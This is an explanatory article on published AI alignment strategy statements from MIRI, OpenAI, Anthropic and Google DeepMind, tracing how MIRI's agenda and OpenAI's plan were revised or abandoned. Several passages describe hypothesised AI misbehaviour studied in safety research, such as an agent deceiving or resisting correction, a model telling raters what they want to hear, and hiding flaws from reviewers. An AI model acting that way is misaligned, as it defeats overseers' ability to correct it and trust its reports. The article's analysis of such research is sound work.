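# Official statements of alignment strategy and how they were revised

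## What is an official statement of alignment strategy?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Some organisations that build or study advanced AI have published documents explaining how they plan to do this. Four such documents, dating from 2014 to 2025, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

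Alignment gets harder as the gap in ability between a system and the people supervising it widens. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice will struggle to spot a grandmaster's. People supervising a system far more competent than human experts would be in the novice's position, and they might not notice in time if the system pursued goals at odds with theirs.

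Organisations define "aligned" in slightly different ways. MIRI's agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), applies the word to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) aims for AI that is aligned with human values and follows human intent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) instead defines misalignment, which occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. One example is a system that gives confident answers which pass human checks, although it knows they are wrong. If a system running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, the paper classes that as a mistake and leaves it to ordinary safety engineering. A system that faithfully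 carried out a developer's harmful wishes would fail MIRI's definition but would not count as misaligned under Google DeepMind's.

The "AGI" in that last title stands for artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. Companies set the threshold differently. Shah and colleagues planned for systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

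A few technical terms recur in the companies' documents. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model on people's ratings of its outputs, so that it produces more of what they prefer. It depends on raters who can judge the work, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that this would become harder for people as models took on tasks such as checking a large codebase for flaws. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Another AI system often helps, for instance by writing criticisms of an answer for a person to weigh. Google DeepMind's researchers use "amplified oversight" for much the same thing. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse engineering the computations inside a neural network into a form people can understand. Anthropic hoped it might eventually allow something like a code review of a model.

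### Why outsiders need the plan in writing

Outsiders have to judge a company's alignment plan as an argument, by examining which methods the company is counting on, what it assumes, and what it would do if the methods failed. Good behaviour from today's model reveals little about whether the plan will work for its successors. OpenAI wrote that aligning its commercial models was much easier than aligning AGI, since people could supervise most of what customers asked for and the models were not smarter than humans. The following March, Anthropic added that if alignment turns out to be essentially unsolvable, the evidence might look reassuring until very powerful systems exist.

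A plan that exists only in conversation is difficult to criticise, because researchers at the same organisation disagree, some of them leave, and an answer in an interview depends partly on the question. A written statement gives critics fixed wording and a date. It also gives the organisation some protection, because the organisation can point to what it wrote when a critic attributes something else to it.

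Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accepted part of this reasoning. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the company deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny" and promised openness about when, how and why its operating principles change. The promise covers five broad principles, such as democratization and resilience. In discussing them, Altman mentioned technical alignment only as work that OpenAI needs to continue. It is unclear whether he meant the promise to cover changes in how OpenAI does that work.

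Organisations also have a decent reason not to commit to their plans, since in a field that moves this quickly, sticking to every plan would probably make their research worse. Anthropic professed "little attachment" to its research plans and likened them to short-term bets, and Shah and colleagues asked readers to treat their approach as exploratory. But this leaves readers with the practical problem of finding out whether a text from 2022 or 2023 still holds.

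### Documents that are easy to mistake for a strategy statement

A strategy statement is a document in which an organisation sets out how it plans to solve or study alignment. A statement that lists research problems and gives reasons for working on them, as MIRI's does, is also a research agenda. AI companies publish plenty of other material about safety, and much of it sounds similar.

- A frontier safety framework is a company policy that ties safeguards to measured model capabilities. An example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks.
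- A behaviour specification is a document that sets out how a model should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as the company's "formal framework for model behavior".
- A mission statement or charter declares what an organisation is for and which principles it will follow. In its Charter, OpenAI commits itself to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.
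- A signed personal essay gives the views of one person, however senior. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used his own website to propose AI legislation. He is Anthropic's chief executive.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. A framework states how the company will protect a model if it has certain capabilities. The reader still needs to know how researchers expect to make a very capable model pursue the right things.

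A behaviour specification describes how a model should behave, but not how the organisation hopes to achieve that behaviour, which is the subject of a strategy statement. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list clearer guidance on how an assistant should respond to false premises among the August 2026 changes to the Model Spec. Someone could agree with all of that guidance and still doubt that OpenAI knows how to make a superhuman system follow it.

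The Charter is the easiest of these examples to mistake for an alignment plan, because OpenAI introduced it as reflecting "the strategy we've refined over the past two years", but that strategy is a corporate one. On alignment, the company promised to do "the research required to make AGI safe" without saying what that research would be. Changes to a mission can still matter. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. Critics may fairly cite this as evidence of the company's priorities, but it doesn't show which alignment methods its researchers were pursuing before or after the change.

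Personal essays can be hard to separate from official statements. Amodei also used his essay to report what Anthropic had done, including its work with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access much like an employee's. Altman also signed his principles, but they appear on OpenAI's website and he wrote them as "we". Because a signature alone doesn't settle whether a text is official, it helps to ask who issued it, and then whether it explains how the organisation expects to get from its present methods to aligning systems more capable than its own staff.

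### The four statements

All four documents pass that check, though they have little else in common as publications.

| Organisation | Statement | Date | Named authors | Length | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* | 23 December 2014 | Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein | 14 pages | Technical report |
| OpenAI | *Our approach to alignment research* | 24 August 2022 | Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu | About 11,000 characters | Web post |
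| Anthropic | *Core views on AI safety* | 8 March 2023 | None | About 42,000 characters | Web post |
| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | April 2025 | 30, beginning with Rohin Shah | About 507,000 characters | arXiv paper |

The Google DeepMind paper is about 46 times as long as OpenAI's post, so it would be unfair to expect the same detail from both. Authorship is a more awkward issue, because three of the four texts carry the names of individual researchers, and an organisation could in principle disown such a text as its authors' opinion. Soares and Fallenstein even hedged by attributing views to themselves, with phrases such as "the authors believe".

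In each case, though, there is good reason to treat the text as official. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the blog post that announced the report, presents it as the institute's own agenda. OpenAI's three authors wrote in the company's voice and on its website. Shah and colleagues described "our approach to building AGI", which must mean Google DeepMind's approach, since thirty researchers do not build AGI by themselves. Anthropic's post has no named authors and is the clearest case of a company speaking for itself. Even there, the writers sometimes attributed their forecasts of AI progress only to "many of us" or "most of us", which suggests that the staff did not all agree.

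### How a statement changes

An organisation that changes its strategy can treat the old text in several ways. Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield AI, publishes a post on its website titled "How we will align advanced AI", in which it names RLHF as its main method.

Six months later the staff rewrite the central paragraphs to make scalable oversight the main method, but keep the post at the same web address. This is an edit in place, which changes a document's text but keeps its address or report number. Larkfield adds a dated line at the top of the post to explain what it changed. This makes the edit flagged at the source, meaning that anyone who opens the document, or the page that hosts it, learns of the change there.

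The next year Larkfield publishes a long paper that takes over the role of the post, so the change is a replacement. The company promotes the paper in a newsletter but forgets to link to it from the old post. The change counts as announced elsewhere because it is public, but a reader who reaches the old post through a search engine can't learn about it from that page.

Then the research team loses faith in scalable oversight and turns to mechanistic interpretability. The old paper stays online unchanged, which makes this a lapse. Larkfield's head of research might describe the new direction in a conference talk, in which case the company has again announced the change elsewhere, or she might say nothing in public.

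Each of these causes a different problem for critics. If an organisation edits a statement in place, a critic who quoted the original wording can appear to have misquoted it unless they saved a copy. If it publishes a replacement, critics can compare the two texts as long as the organisation keeps the old one online. A lapse is the hardest to detect because there is no new text and usually no date on which the old one stopped being true.

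The definition of an edit in place includes report numbers because MIRI used the same number, 2014–8, for two versions of a technical report. The second version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), has a different title, and much of its wording differs from the first. MIRI's agenda page still dates it 2014, so a citation that gives only the authors, the year and the report number could refer to either version.

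### Three tests

How much weight an outsider can put on a statement depends first on how often the organisation has revised it. Dated notes, successor documents and comparisons between saved copies help outsiders count the revisions. The count is a minimum because it misses small edits that nobody archived.

The second test is whether the organisation told readers about a revision, and where. A notice posted with the document serves everyone who consults it, but an announcement elsewhere serves people who already follow the organisation closely and are least likely to need it.

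The third test is whether the statement is authoritative, meaning that a critic could properly quote it as the organisation's present position without checking with its staff. The first two tests are relevant to this one but don't decide it. An unaltered ten-year-old text is authoritative if the organisation still stands by it, and a text revised every month can be authoritative as long as the current version is easy to identify.

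A statement can be authoritative without being binding. A critic can fairly quote an authoritative statement as the company's view, but can fairly call it a promise only where the company committed itself to something. Research plans contain few such commitments.

An organisation can usually meet the third test with a dated line at the top of the page saying whether its general approach still stands. It need not record every change of emphasis, since a research team may change direction between one experiment and the next.

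## What did MIRI's 2014 agenda say, and what became of it?

MIRI published its agenda in December 2014 as a set of mathematical problems for researchers to work on before anyone built an AI system smarter than people. It later revised the text under the same report number and moved most of its effort to other plans. By mid-2024, the team still working on the agenda's problems was no longer part of MIRI.

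### The case for doing the theory first

Soares and Fallenstein argued that a superintelligent agent would by default have reason to take resources that people are using, because more resources help with almost any goal, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it. To avoid this, developers would have to specify beneficial goals formally and build an agent that reliably pursued the goals they gave it. Since their first version was bound to contain mistakes, they would also need the agent to help them fix it.

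Soares and Fallenstein thought that even extensive testing could not settle whether a system met these challenges. They pointed to a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could never have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A superintelligent system might find much stranger solutions after it left the test environment. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal understanding of the problem such a system is meant to solve, and of why a particular design should solve it. Researchers could start on the problem immediately, but explaining why a design should solve it would have to wait for real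 designs.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that searches a tree of moves and replies, an idea Poe lacked. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the full search knows what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to reach the same kind of understanding of general intelligence.

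MIRI acknowledged in the agenda that engineers often build things before they understand them, and that someone might even reach superintelligence with poorly understood methods. But it argued that such a system was unlikely to be aligned. The fact that neural networks became powerful without much theory therefore doesn't refute the agenda. A critic has to show that developers can also align powerful systems without much theory.

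MIRI's 2014 agenda divided the work into six topics. The first four concern reliability, where MIRI thought researchers could already tackle the most questions.

- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it can find the things its goals refer to inside its own model of that world.
- **Decision theory:** how to identify the best action open to an agent.
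- **Logical uncertainty:** how to assign probabilities to statements that follow from what an agent already knows, when it has not had time to work them out.
- **Vingean reflection**, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how an agent can justify trusting a successor that is smarter than itself, since it cannot predict everything the successor will do.
- **Error tolerance:** how to design an agent that accepts correction. One small version of the problem asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.
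- **Value learning:** how an agent can learn what its operators want from examples that leave gaps. After training on pictures of happy people, an agent might build animatronic dolls that mimic happiness.

MIRI selected problems using four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, or concrete enough for immediate progress, and uncrowded, with few others studying it. MIRI left out program verification, which it considered crucial, because that field already had an active research community. A problem also had to focus on alignment in particular. Finally, it had to be unsafe for developers to delegate to machines. An AI system with incentives to deceive its programmers might still do good work on computer vision, but the programmers could hardly trust it to design the methods for correcting it.

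The agenda was easiest to challenge on its choice of research topics. Some readers thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research, and Soares and Fallenstein conceded that progress on them could make intelligent systems easier to design. They replied that the same progress would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design. The chess analogy makes this plausible, but they had no way to measure which effect would be larger. The value of such research was still disputed when the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed it and Daniel Dewey, who worked there, wrote his own assessment.

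### An example: the action an agent will not take

Decision theory is a good example of the kind of problem MIRI had in mind. A textbook agent works out what would happen if it took each available action, then picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But an agent that is a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. If its code leads it to output "defect", then its code rules out cooperating. The agent still has to work out what would happen if it cooperated, because otherwise it cannot compare its options.

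Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the difficulty with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For example, each player might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector might get 5 points and the other player none.

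Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's action as fixed, because neither player can physically affect the other. Defecting then earns 5 points instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 point instead of 0 if it defects. The program therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1 point. But two identical programs in identical positions must act alike, so they could only have earned 3 points each or 1 point each, and the program should have cooperated.

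It is easy to add a rule that identical copies always match, but hard to decide what counts as a copy. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or it might act the same way only 98 per cent of the time. If the program assumes a 98 per cent chance of a match whichever action it takes, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 points on average, and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. But nobody had a general theory of when an agent may assume that another program's behaviour would vary with its own in this way.

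MIRI considered this a practical matter, since real agents must deal with others that can predict them well, if imperfectly. It also feared that causal reasoning was good enough to produce a superintelligent system, which would then systematically act badly even if its goals were fine. MIRI did report some progress. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had written programs that read each other's source code and cooperate based on what they can prove about each other, without letting an opponent exploit them. But this result covered only one small game, and MIRI wanted a procedure that would work in any environment.

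### Two texts under one number

The later version of report 2014–8, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has almost the same research programme as the earlier one. Both versions contain the same fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem. Most of Soares and Fallenstein's changes were to their argument for working on these problems.

| Subject | Older text | Later text | Kind of change |
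|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of superhuman AI | "Barring catastrophe, it seems clear" that AI will reach or pass human level | AI will pass human level "if progress in artificial intelligence continues unabated" | Modest change of substance |
| Priority of theory | "it is crucial that the theory come first" | "it is crucial that certain theoretical insights come first" | Substantive: a narrower claim |
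| Benefit for alignment | Aligned systems become "drastically easier" to design | They become "markedly easier" to design | Substantive: a weaker claim |
| Prospect of full solutions | No direct estimate | "less clear whether they can be fully solved" | Substantive: an added doubt |
| Risk of irrelevance | A short section, "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" | One sentence | Mostly editorial |
| Whose interests count | Human interests in the definition of "aligned" | The same, with a footnote that adds sentient animals and machines | Substantive, though outside the research problems |

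The change about theory matters most to a critic. The older version required developers of safety-critical AI to have the theory before they built the system. The later version required only some of it and did not specify how much. This made the position easier to accept but harder to test. The revision was also incomplete, because the discussion near the end of the later version keeps the older one's goal of ensuring that "theoretical understanding comes first".

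The new opening is a smaller revision than it looks, because the old claim already made an exception for catastrophe. The later wording also allows for a deliberate halt to AI progress. This fits MIRI's present policy, although the aim may simply have been a more careful first paragraph.

MIRI kept its doubts when it revised the agenda. In a one-paragraph section on irrelevance, it had accepted that early work might prove useless but argued that waiting until the last minute was worse. It replaced that section with a sentence that makes the same argument. The revision also expresses doubt about full solutions, and MIRI had already acknowledged in the older text that fully satisfactory theories might be unobtainable.

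When MIRI revised the agenda, it moved the four selection criteria from the end of the report to the beginning and dropped an argument about delegating the research. The older version considered building a system that makes "good enough" decisions, restricting it to areas where people trust those decisions, and having it develop a better decision theory. MIRI rejected the idea because people did not yet know enough even for this indirect approach. The later version keeps only the conclusion that such work is hard to delegate safely. Readers might have wanted the full argument later, when OpenAI proposed to have AI systems do alignment research.

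On 15 July 2016 MIRI added a note to the page on which it had announced the agenda, giving the paper's new title and reporting that it would appear in a Springer anthology, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, in 2017. MIRI explained that the new title was meant to distinguish the agenda from another that it was about to pursue in parallel. It flagged the change of title at the source but not the edit in place to the text, so a reader would naturally assume that only the title was new.

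There may also have been an earlier edit. In the excerpt on the announcement page, it is "necessary" to gain a solid theoretical understanding of why a system is aligned, while in the surviving older PDF it is "important". A single word is weak evidence, and someone may have changed it while preparing the excerpt.

MIRI kept the older PDF online in a folder named "obsolete", so anyone can still compare the versions. The folder name gives some warning, but it appears only in the web address, and a person who has downloaded the file sees an ordinary technical report. Outsiders also saved parts of the original wording, for example in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

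Two years after the note, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the institute as having published *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2014, when the report still had its older title. The mistake is harmless, but it would confuse anyone who looked for the report in an archive from 2014.

MIRI flagged a much smaller edit in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), which opens with a dated notice that the post now uses "embedded world-models" in place of "naturalized world-models". A similar line on the agenda's first page would have been enough to tell readers that the argument had been revised.

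### The machine learning agenda of 2016

The 2014 agenda is on its announcement page and on a standing page that lists the report with its supporting papers. A July 2016 note on the announcement page names MIRI's next agenda, but MIRI didn't add references there to any later plans. As of April 2024, the standing page didn't refer to any of the agenda's successors, including the 2016 one. Apart from the 2016 note, MIRI announced everything described below elsewhere.

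In May 2016 MIRI announced a research programme on machine learning. The 2014 agenda was meant to apply however and whenever advanced AI arrived, while the new programme focused on what developers would need if AGI grew out of techniques like those already in use. Jessica Taylor led it. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of the research team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year.

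In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues surveyed eight areas of research on how to give a system the right objective and how to avoid serious harm when the objective is slightly wrong. *New paper*, the MIRI post that introduced the survey that July, gives the example of a cooking robot that notices the fridge is nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat is food. One line of research would have the robot recognise that the question is unclear and ask a person. Another would have it assume that anything doubtful is not food, since a cook does less harm by underestimating what is edible.

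The new agenda only partly replaced the old one. MIRI said it would split its time about equally between the two, and it explained how their topics corresponded. In its strategy post that August, MIRI added that the machine learning work would mainly address error tolerance and value specification, the challenges on which work on the 2014 agenda had produced the least.

Each year Nate Soares, by then MIRI's head, predicted how much progress the institute would make on the 2014 topics and later scored the result, on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the scores.

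| Topic | 2015: predicted, actual | 2016: predicted, actual | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

Naturalized induction is the part of the world-models topic about how an agent learns about a world it belongs to. These are one person's ratings of his own institute, and each reflects only the largest result of the year. Still, they suggest that the research on reasoning met or beat expectations, while the research on making an agent accept correction fell short two years running. Few organisations make it this easy for outsiders to check a research agenda against its results.

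When MIRI summarised its past strategies in January 2024, it left out the machine learning agenda, which had taken half of its researchers' time. It described the agent foundations work that began in 2013 and then the engineering-heavy research of 2017 to 2020.

### Private research, 2017 to 2020

MIRI next changed its plans because its forecasts had changed. In the 2017 strategy post, MIRI reported that its researchers had come to think AGI was somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035, partly because of the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. They still thought there was a medium to high probability that it would arrive later. MIRI planned to explore new directions and keep that work private until at least late 2017, in case it helped someone build AGI sooner. It would also continue its agent foundations research, as MIRI (2017) repeated in that year's fundraising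 post.

In November 2018 MIRI extended the secrecy to most of its research. Under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares explained in the same post that he thought the team would move faster if it did not have to explain half-formed ideas, and that outsiders would get little from them anyway. He also worried that a better theory of alignment could help people build more capable AI, much as probability theory had helped to make machine learning possible. Researchers mindful of this risk had been holding back from some ideas, and reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

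The 2014 agenda contained a milder form of the same worry. In it, MIRI conceded that its research topics might help with AI design in general, but judged the benefit to alignment worth that risk and published. By 2018 MIRI was no longer willing to assume that the benefit outweighed the risk.

Soares acknowledged the drawbacks, expecting MIRI to find it harder to hire researchers, get useful criticism from outside and show donors that its work deserved support. Outsiders could also no longer judge whether the strategy was working. They knew that the new work involved building software, much of it written in Haskell, and that MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. Soares also mentioned having found a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, and said the paper would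 be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

In this post, MIRI described the 2014 problems as still "a major focus", but the agenda's categories were shifting. Earlier that year, Scott Garrabrant, who took over the annual predictions from Soares, had sorted MIRI's alignment research into five categories.

Two years later, the new directions had disappointed the people who started them. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Nobody outside MIRI could help him find out, because so little of the work was public. Some of the staff left, and MIRI began looking for a new plan.

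Soares's verdict of failure was about the research directions MIRI began in 2017, but it is easily misapplied to MIRI's other research. The LessWrong user who posted *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations* understood MIRI to have given up on its main approach, and at first called that approach "agent foundations". The user later changed the wording and pointed readers to a comment on MIRI's continuing work on the 2014 problems. MIRI still counted two frameworks from its more theoretical work, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public research of 2020.

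MIRI's website did not help readers tell these programmes apart. In January 2021, a few weeks after the strategy post, its home page still had a link labelled "Technical Agenda".

### From research to policy

MIRI changed its strategy again during 2023 and announced the change on 4 January 2024. In a post by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, MIRI (2024) set out objectives in policy, communications and research, with research probably a lower priority than the other two. On policy, MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had changed its strategy because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because it had been pleasantly surprised by how seriously the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction.

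According to a footnote to the post, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human cognition, then leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. This was far from the position of the 2014 agenda, which had Soares as its lead author and ended by advising people to begin alignment research as soon as possible.

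Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Another footnote contains a long objection from a colleague named Lisa, who argued that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work in support of regulation, such as research on safety standards, and expected more from persuading scientists and AI companies than from regulatory success within three years.

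The agenda's page did not reflect any of this. In April 2024 it still listed Soares and Fallenstein's report under an introduction stating that smarter-than-human systems "may be many decades away". But in the January post, MIRI had said that AGI no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more years away, and had reported a poll in which its researchers gave a median forecast of nine years. Someone who quoted the page on timelines would therefore have misrepresented MIRI's view.

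MIRI stated its new order of priorities more firmly in other posts that spring. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls public communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority", with continued support for various technical programmes. In May, MIRI (2024) confirmed in a post on communications strategy that technical alignment research now ranked below policy, communications and technical governance (research on how governments could monitor and restrict AI development).

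The people still working on the agenda's problems, the Agent Foundations team, left MIRI soon afterwards. MIRI told its newsletter readers that the team would be "parting ways" with the institute at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, who had been on the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it as part of the change of strategy. In January, Bourgon had said that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team. He had also warned that research would probably rank lower, but readers could not have inferred from his post that this team would be gone within six months.

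At the end of the year, MIRI said it had begun to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and to move into communications and governance in 2023. For 2025 it planned to hire in both areas and publish a book. Its communications team said MIRI would try to convince policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

By about May 2025, MIRI had a new research agenda from its Technical Governance Team, which the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page lists as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The 2014 agenda covered what researchers must understand before they could align a superintelligent system, whereas the new one covered how governments could prevent a catastrophe. MIRI's priorities have changed so often that even the 2025 agenda is not a reliable guide to its position in late 2026, and a critic should confirm that position with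 MIRI. The 2014 report is authoritative only as a record of what MIRI thought in the mid-2010s.

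## How has OpenAI's account of its approach changed since 2022?

In August 2022 OpenAI planned to build a trustworthy AI system that could solve alignment problems people could not. The company still plans to use AI for this, but it has since dissolved the team it set up to do so, changed its mind about what kind of system should do the research, and come to depend on a way of checking models that was not part of the 2022 plan. In November 2026 its leaders also called for limits on how far AI should surpass people, even if researchers succeed in aligning it.

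### The plan of August 2022

OpenAI described three "pillars" in its 2022 post: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate AI, and training models to do alignment research.

OpenAI had already applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to its language model GPT-3 to produce a class of models called InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT to an ordinary pretrained model a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly ten people working full time for a year. But InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, made untrue statements or produced toxic text. Some customers also found it much less creative, which OpenAI had not noticed when it tested the models on public benchmarks.

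OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI, because a model might learn to tell people what they want to hear when they can't judge its work. The post proposed having models help people judge such work, mainly through recursive reward modelling. Developers first use human feedback to train a model on a task that people can judge. That model then helps people judge a harder task, and developers use these assisted judgements to train the next model. In principle, they can repeat this on harder and harder tasks.

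Someone who hasn't read a book needs a long time to check a summary of it, so OpenAI trained a model to write chapter summaries that the person could compare the book summary with. Another model browsed the web and supplied quotes and links to help people check facts. A third wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who saw the comments found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The comments also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong.

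This was good evidence that models can help an attentive reader, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's main worry, that a capable model might have some reason to leave the worst flaws in its work out of its comments. The 50 per cent rise also doesn't show how many flaws the readers still missed.

OpenAI wanted models to do alignment research because it knew of no method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought people would struggle to find one. It hoped to build a system that could search for better methods faster than people could. Human researchers would gradually shift from producing most of the research to reviewing it, which OpenAI believed was substantially easier. The system would need to match people only in the relevant fields, and OpenAI expected such a "narrower" system to be easier to align than a general one or one much smarter than people. Language models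 seemed well suited to the work because they had already learned a good deal about human values from the internet, and because researchers could set many of the tasks as writing or coding.

The post contains no experimental results for this part of the plan. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were not yet capable enough and that it did not know when they would be.

It listed five limitations:

- The plan gave too little weight to robustness and interpretability, in which OpenAI said it was underinvesting.
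- An AI assistant's subtle biases or weaknesses might grow when people relied on it to evaluate other AI.
- Aligning AGI would probably involve very different problems from aligning current models. If AI advanced in sudden jumps, most of the lessons from InstructGPT might not be directly useful.
- The hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with producing a good training signal, although OpenAI thought developers would need one anyway.
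- A model capable enough to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it properly.

The last of these could make the plan fail, because OpenAI needed a model capable enough to make progress on alignment but safe enough to use before anyone had solved alignment, and there may be no such model. MIRI had rejected a similar form of delegation as premature in 2014. OpenAI's reply was in effect a bet that there would be a useful period when models could do the research and people could still check it.

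### Superalignment: a deadline and a budget

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to carry out the riskiest part of the plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, set the team the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

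The automated researcher had moved from the end of the 2022 post to the centre of the 2023 plan, and OpenAI now set out how it would align the first one:

1. Train it, using other AI systems to help evaluate its work, and study how its behaviour carries over to tasks that people can't supervise.
2. Check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal computations.
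3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI's method now included robustness and interpretability, the two areas it had admitted to neglecting. Deliberately training misaligned models was also new. This gives researchers a known fault to look for, although a model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

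OpenAI also changed its assessment of RLHF. In 2022 it called the technique a core building block for its more ambitious proposals, and thought it could probably build systems that substantially advanced alignment research "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". In 2023 it wrote that its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that it needed scientific and technical breakthroughs. The two positions are compatible, since existing methods might be enough for the first automated researcher, which could then find the breakthroughs. But the 2022 post on its own gives a more reassuring impression.

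The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges in four years, by July 2027. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, described the plan as building a trustworthy human-level researcher and "using it to solve the rest of the problem". OpenAI said in a footnote that success required a solution with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. Few alignment plans include both a deadline and a standard of proof that the company can't declare met on its own.

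OpenAI also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

### The end of the team

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

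Kahn (2024) interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. Five of the sources said the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss Altman and the staff revolted, but one said it had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

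It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described the team as its main research bet on that problem, so it could have counted work by other teams. On the most lenient reading, OpenAI still had three years to deliver. Even so, it was plainly not treating the team as its main bet when it turned down the team's requests and then dissolved it, and it published no figures that would support a more favourable account.

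In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, just as people might one day have to control systems smarter than themselves. Kahn's source said that the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

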